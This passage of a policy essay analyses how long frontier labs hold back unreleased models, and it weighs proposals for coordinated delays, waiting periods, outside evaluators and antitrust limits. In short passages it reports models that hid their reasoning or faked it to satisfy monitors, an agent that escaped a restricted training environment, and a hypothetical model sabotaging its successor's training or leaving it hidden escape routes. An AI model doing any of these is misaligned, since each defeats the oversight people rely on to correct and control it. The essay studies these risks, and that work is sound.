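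The lost weeks did little visible commercial harm, since OpenAI still caught up with Anthropic in business spending by late October. The effect on research may have been more serious. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Anthropic did not pause alongside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

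### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covered February to July and referred to two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to sell.

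This is weak evidence that Anthropic had a large hidden lead. Anthropic reported that Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos Preview had improved on Opus 4.6. Any lab that trains several experimental versions is likely to have one that beats its current product on some tasks, especially those involving the lab's own code and tools. The lab may also use what it learns from an experiment in another model that it sells. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three weeks after the report, so customers may have received much of the same progress through that model.

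Comparing models from different companies is harder still. When Anthropic published the report, OpenAI's staff were using Astra, which was also not yet on sale. Nobody outside the two companies could say whether Model 2 or Astra was better. Anthropic itself was less sure than before of how capable its models were, because its most concrete tests had become too easy for them.

Anthropic's use of Model 2 shows that a lab can get value from a model without selling it. The company ran it "heavily" even though customers also wanted the chips. But Anthropic never planned to release the model, so rivals could not have hastened its release, and we can't tell from this case how much competitive pressure the company could have withstood.

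### Stronger models inside both companies

By November, the people who spoke to Mills were saying that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were far more powerful than anything the companies sold. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

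Their main worry was control. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Such behaviour is also dangerous inside a company, as an Anthropic spokesperson noted in reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The public already knew some of what these models could do. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. These achievements show that the internal systems were very strong at mathematics, but they are a poor guide to how many months ahead of the public models those systems were. A lab can also give a research project far more computing power than any customer would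 pay for, as OpenAI may have done with the Navier-Stokes problem.

The sources were anonymous, and employees who want slower development have a reason to stress the danger. But there were many sources, from both companies, and neither company denied having much stronger models. Both were also still releasing improved products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in the two weeks before the article appeared.

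The report is also weak evidence that either company had pulled away from the other, since both had stronger models. Mills describes one proposal in which the companies would keep the models internal and sell products built with them, for example in science or business. A lab that did this could earn money from a withheld model, so it would have less commercial reason to release it.

### Whether labs now hold models for longer

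GPT-4 still has the longest well-documented wait before a major release. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, 218 days passed between the end of its training and its release, compared with about 114 for the Mythos class. OpenAI held Astra for at least 27 days, and its description of the wait as "weeks" suggests that it was not much longer.

These three cases give no sign that labs are taking longer to release the models they do sell. If anything, the wait has become shorter as rivals have drawn closer. OpenAI held GPT-4 for only about a third of its exclusive window. Anthropic waited 105 days, half as long as OpenAI, but took a much greater commercial risk because the window for Mythos Preview was only 58 days.

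A list of released models leaves out those that labs are still holding back. Anthropic, for example, has never put Mythos Preview or Model 2 on general sale. If GPT-6.2 Astra was the model behind OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result in September, OpenAI held it for at least two months before releasing it on 17 November. If it was a different model, OpenAI had still not released it by early December, nearly three months after the result. The typical holding time could therefore be growing even though every completed wait since GPT-4's has been shorter.

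Informal estimates from people who follow the labs are somewhat higher than the completed cases. *Model access for third-parties*, for example, predicts a lag of three to six months. The 105 days for the Mythos class (3.5 months) are near the bottom of that range, and the known part of Astra's wait is well below it. If labs are always one model ahead of their customers, the lag would be a little over three months, because each of the two companies has recently released a model about every 102 days.

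Brinton's figures for Anthropic allow a rough check of the informal range. The company's internal models were on average five points ahead of its public ones, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, or two months at twice that pace. A lag of two to four months fits most of the evidence for 2026, so the lower half of the informal range looks about right. For the lag to reach six months, the models described in November would have to stay private for a good while longer.

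### Why the delays ended when they did

Most of the causes of these delays were unrelated to competition. Anthropic needed filters that would stop ordinary customers from using a Mythos-class model for attacks. OpenAI had to repair its own security after the Hugging Face break-in, then test whether Astra would resist misuse. The government's review before Astra's launch may have added time, although OpenAI would not describe the process. Both companies were short of chips. A lab with no rivals would have faced the same obstacles and might have taken longer to overcome them.

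Competition can explain only why the labs did not wait longer, and the evidence for this is circumstantial. Neither company said it released a model because of a rival. OpenAI did aim Astra directly at Anthropic's customers. Its launch table was full of Claude scores, and Astra cost the same as Anthropic's Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative. But OpenAI launched Astra six days after restarting the paused training run, so finishing its security work explains the date at least as well as competition does.

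Both companies also largely avoided having to choose between caution and sales by selling a version with safeguards. OpenAI let customers use Astra for code review and repair but made it refuse to build working attacks, and reserved more advanced cyber work for vetted testers. Forlini reports that OpenAI saw defensive security as a critical source of revenue, and the company planned to widen access within weeks. Competitive pressure may therefore also shorten the wait for these restricted abilities, especially now that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have some of them.

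Rivals caught up about as soon as the estimate of a few months predicted, but the consequences were milder than it implied. Anthropic stayed in second place for 47 days without obvious damage, and OpenAI gained business customers while Fable 5 outscored everything OpenAI sold. Both labs had a good older model on sale, so neither had to release its best one as soon as a rival caught up. Both also released a new flagship within about three and a half months of its first known internal use. No lab in 2026 kept its best model private long enough for everything it sold to become clearly worse than a rival's products, so these cases cannot show how quickly customers would leave if one did.

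## What changes when several leading labs hold back together

The argument's second premise is that a rival will sell what it builds. By the end of November 2026, that looked less certain than it had in the spring. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and OpenAI was asking every lab to accept common limits. If the leader's closest rivals also wait, the leader can withhold its model until some other developer sells a comparable one.

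### The nearest developer that will sell

The table combines the typical gaps among closed labs with the gaps for open-weight models in 2026.

| Who holds back | Who sells a comparable model first | Typical lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | the second closed lab | 3.3 months |
| The leader and the second lab | the third closed lab or an open-weight developer | 4 to 5.5 months |
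| Every closed lab | an open-weight developer | 4 to 6 months |
| Every closed lab and open-weight developer | nobody | no competitive limit |

These lags are measured from the leader's general release, so any earlier internal use adds to them. Even if every closed lab held back too, the leader would gain only three weeks to three months over waiting alone, because open-weight developers are close behind. It might gain more if its customers need the abilities that private tests measure, since open-weight models trail by eight to ten months on those tests.

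If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back, their agreement could end sooner. Meta and xAI were five or six months behind in August, but Meta's next model outscored GPT-6 Astra on one of the two main indices in September.

The labs would also start losing customers before anyone matched their hidden models. Suppose they stop improving what they sell and keep models for their own staff that are five ECI points better. An open-weight developer six months behind is seven points below their products. At 14 points a year, it will match those products in six months and the hidden models in about ten. The labs could stay ahead by releasing small improvements, but they would then have to agree on how large each lab's improvements could be.

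Followers might slow down if every leading lab held back, because they would have no new closed model to study or distil. When only one lab withholds its model, followers can use another lab's.

### Waiting for separate reasons

Labs can hold back at the same time without an agreement. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

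Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. It said no incident had prompted the delay, which had let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a very substantial delay when American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about 40% of the time the second lab typically needs to catch up. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed.

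If several labs are withholding models at the same time for unrelated reasons, the overlap may not last, because the first lab to resolve its own problem can start selling. Suppose each of three labs has a 60% chance of still withholding its model after three months. The chance that all three are still withholding is about 22% if their reasons are unrelated, but could be close to 60% if they are all worried about the same danger.

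### Why an unenforced agreement is hard to keep

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

A promise to wait would not remove that pressure. Suppose two labs have comparable finished models and agree not to release them for three months. The table uses assumed figures to show what one lab gains or loses.

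| | The other lab waits | The other lab sells |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | gains $3 billion | loses $4 billion |
| This lab sells | gains $5 billion | gains nothing |

The two labs face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off selling, whether or not the other sells, so both sell and gain nothing, although each could have had $3 billion if both had waited.

The temptation to break the agreement is weaker if the other lab can respond quickly. Everyone can see a release, so a lab that broke the agreement might have the market to itself for only one month instead of three. It would then gain about $1.7 billion, less than it would get by waiting. An agreement about releases could therefore hold without enforcement if each member had a safe, tested model ready to sell.

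An agreement to delay internal use is harder to keep because rivals cannot see when someone breaks it. If a new model made research 25% faster, a lab that secretly used it during a 60-day wait would gain about two weeks on a rival that kept its promise, and it could do the same with every new model.

### What outside verification could do

Amodei proposed a remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. His plan had three steps:

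1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with access to a lab's records could check when staff first used a model and for what. If each lab trusted the evaluators at the others, it would have less reason to break its promise for fear that a rival already had.

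The evaluators would have to make difficult judgements, such as whether a program that cleans training data counts as research on the next model. They would also need to avoid revealing how advanced a lab's models were when reporting whether it had kept its promise, because in economic models of pre-emption, firms that can see each other's progress move earlier.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that labs check each other's safety claims. He also wants common limits that labs promise not to pass until they understand their models better, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity mainly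 tracks pretraining, so a lab could stay within such a limit and still improve its models through reinforcement learning. Pachocki's plan includes other measurements to account for this.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for labs to show their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

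A common limit would affect the gap differently from a common delay. The leader would reach the limit first and have to stop, while a rival 3.3 months behind could continue until it caught up. The leader would keep its lead only if it could prove its safeguards before then.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord also supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But in early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's first essay.

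### What the law could require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. The law would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it".

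The speed limit would be a waiting period during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future ones more capable. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

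A White House executive order of 2 June asks labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

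The government has already made both leading labs wait. Axios reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and that a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A nominally voluntary system can therefore hold back several labs at once, at least for a short time.

Federal testers might also verify an agreement between labs, but the labs would have to trust the testers' independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office.

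The labs disagree about what a law should contain. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

### Delaying release and delaying internal use

These two kinds of delay have opposite effects on the gap between a lab's internal models and the ones it sells. If a lab delays a release while its staff use the model, the public falls further behind. If it delays using the model for research, the lab gives up some of its head start:

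research head start = holding time − waiting period

Anthropic held the Mythos class back from the public for 105 days. If its researchers had needed to wait 14 days before using it to build a successor, they would still have had a 91-day head start over the public. A 90-day wait would have cut that to 15 days. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back for at least 27 days. If it held the model for exactly 27 days, then under a 60-day wait customers would have had Astra 33 days before OpenAI could use it to build a successor.

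Delaying a finished model's use in research also gives a lab less reason to withhold the model from release, because much of the benefit of withholding it comes from faster research. By contrast, a compulsory delay to all releases would protect a lab from being overtaken by others under the same rule, while its researchers could still use the model to work faster.

If only American closed labs delay their releases, other developers gain on them. A 30-day review would delay each of these labs by a month, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. Open-weight models would trail them by about three to five months instead of four to six.

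In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much each delay would slow AI progress. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay slowed progress by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

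Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new AI model. It is still only a few months because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts are very uncertain, and since both come from one model, their similarity adds little confidence.

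Critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might need six more generations once it is improving itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but a lab that waited 90 days while its rivals did not would lose much of the advantage of a typical lead.

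### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period but wants the model to be on public sale during it. Under his amendment, no lab could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. A lab could still keep a model private, but then it could not use that model to build a successor. For models that build successors, the research head start would become −90 days or less.

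Patel hopes the rule would help labs find alignment problems, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent one company from gaining too much power. It would also weaken the main commercial reason for keeping a model private.

One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model a lab cannot trust with the public is even more dangerous when it builds its successor, because it could corrupt the next model's training or leave hidden ways for that model to escape. This is a good answer if the danger is that the model will disobey. But it is weaker if the danger is that the model will obey a user who wants to build a biological weapon, because a lab can screen and monitor a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers.

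The amendment could also encourage labs to hurry. The 90 days start at release, so each extra week of safety testing beforehand would delay work on the next model by a week, even though Patel says labs should take the time they need to build safeguards. His rule would also strongly discourage joint withholding, because labs could not use models they kept private to build better ones.

Developers outside the rule might benefit most. For 90 days, a foreign lab could use an American model for research that the model's own developer was not allowed to do. Making public models refuse to help with AI research, as Patel suggests, would only partly prevent this. The second lab typically catches up about 100 days after the leader's release. If the rule didn't cover a rival that close behind, the rival could already be using an equal model internally by day 90, when the leader could first use its own.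 If the rule did cover the rival, it would have to release its model and wait too, so the leader would keep its lead.

### How much delay the lead over China allows

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Measurements support him on the lead. In July 2026, the best Chinese model was four to five months behind on the ECI, and Chinese models were forecast to take under nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview.

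The same limit applies to a gradual slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to three-quarters of China's pace. China will draw level after 24 months, when American labs will have made 18 months of progress. The slowdown will have delayed them by six months, the length of the original lead. A complete stop would use up the same lead in six months. Only measures that also slow China could gain more time.

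Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In September, he wrote that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A year or two is longer than the measured lead, so his plan depends on either keeping export controls, which could slow Chinese labs, or reaching an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true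 of precautions lasting a few months, but it doesn't address Lifland's case for a slowdown of many years.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but each may decide on its own to wait. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

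Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. In his first essay, he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

The subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed on something, and similar public statements may not be enough. A written promise by several labs to delay their releases would be much riskier, because it would directly restrict what customers could buy. Common safety tests would probably be easier to defend. A law requiring every lab to wait would largely avoid that legal risk, since each would be obeying the government, not making a deal with competitors.

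### Open-weight developers outside the agreement

The White House plan to vet AI models would leave out the developers most likely to end a joint delay in releases. According to three people familiar with the plan, it covers top American models but exempts open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If only the closed labs waited, they would lose customers to open-weight developers, and attackers could download models that nobody had vetted.

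OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that a developer cannot revoke access to published weights, update their safeguards or stop people from misusing them. But restrictions on these models would also benefit closed labs commercially by weakening price competition. If the restrictions were effective, closed labs could hold back together for longer without losing customers.

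David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large labs can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments, but developers of small, specialised models cannot. Exempting models well below the frontier would answer much of this objection, but it would not help a company that wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model.

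The closed labs' safety argument could be right even though it also serves their commercial interest. Testers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, for example. But supporters of open-weight models see the lack of central control as an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

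A ban on selling Chinese open-weight models in the United States would protect closed labs' American sales more than it would prevent misuse. American businesses would probably obey it, but criminals could still download the weights, and customers in other countries could still switch to the Chinese models.
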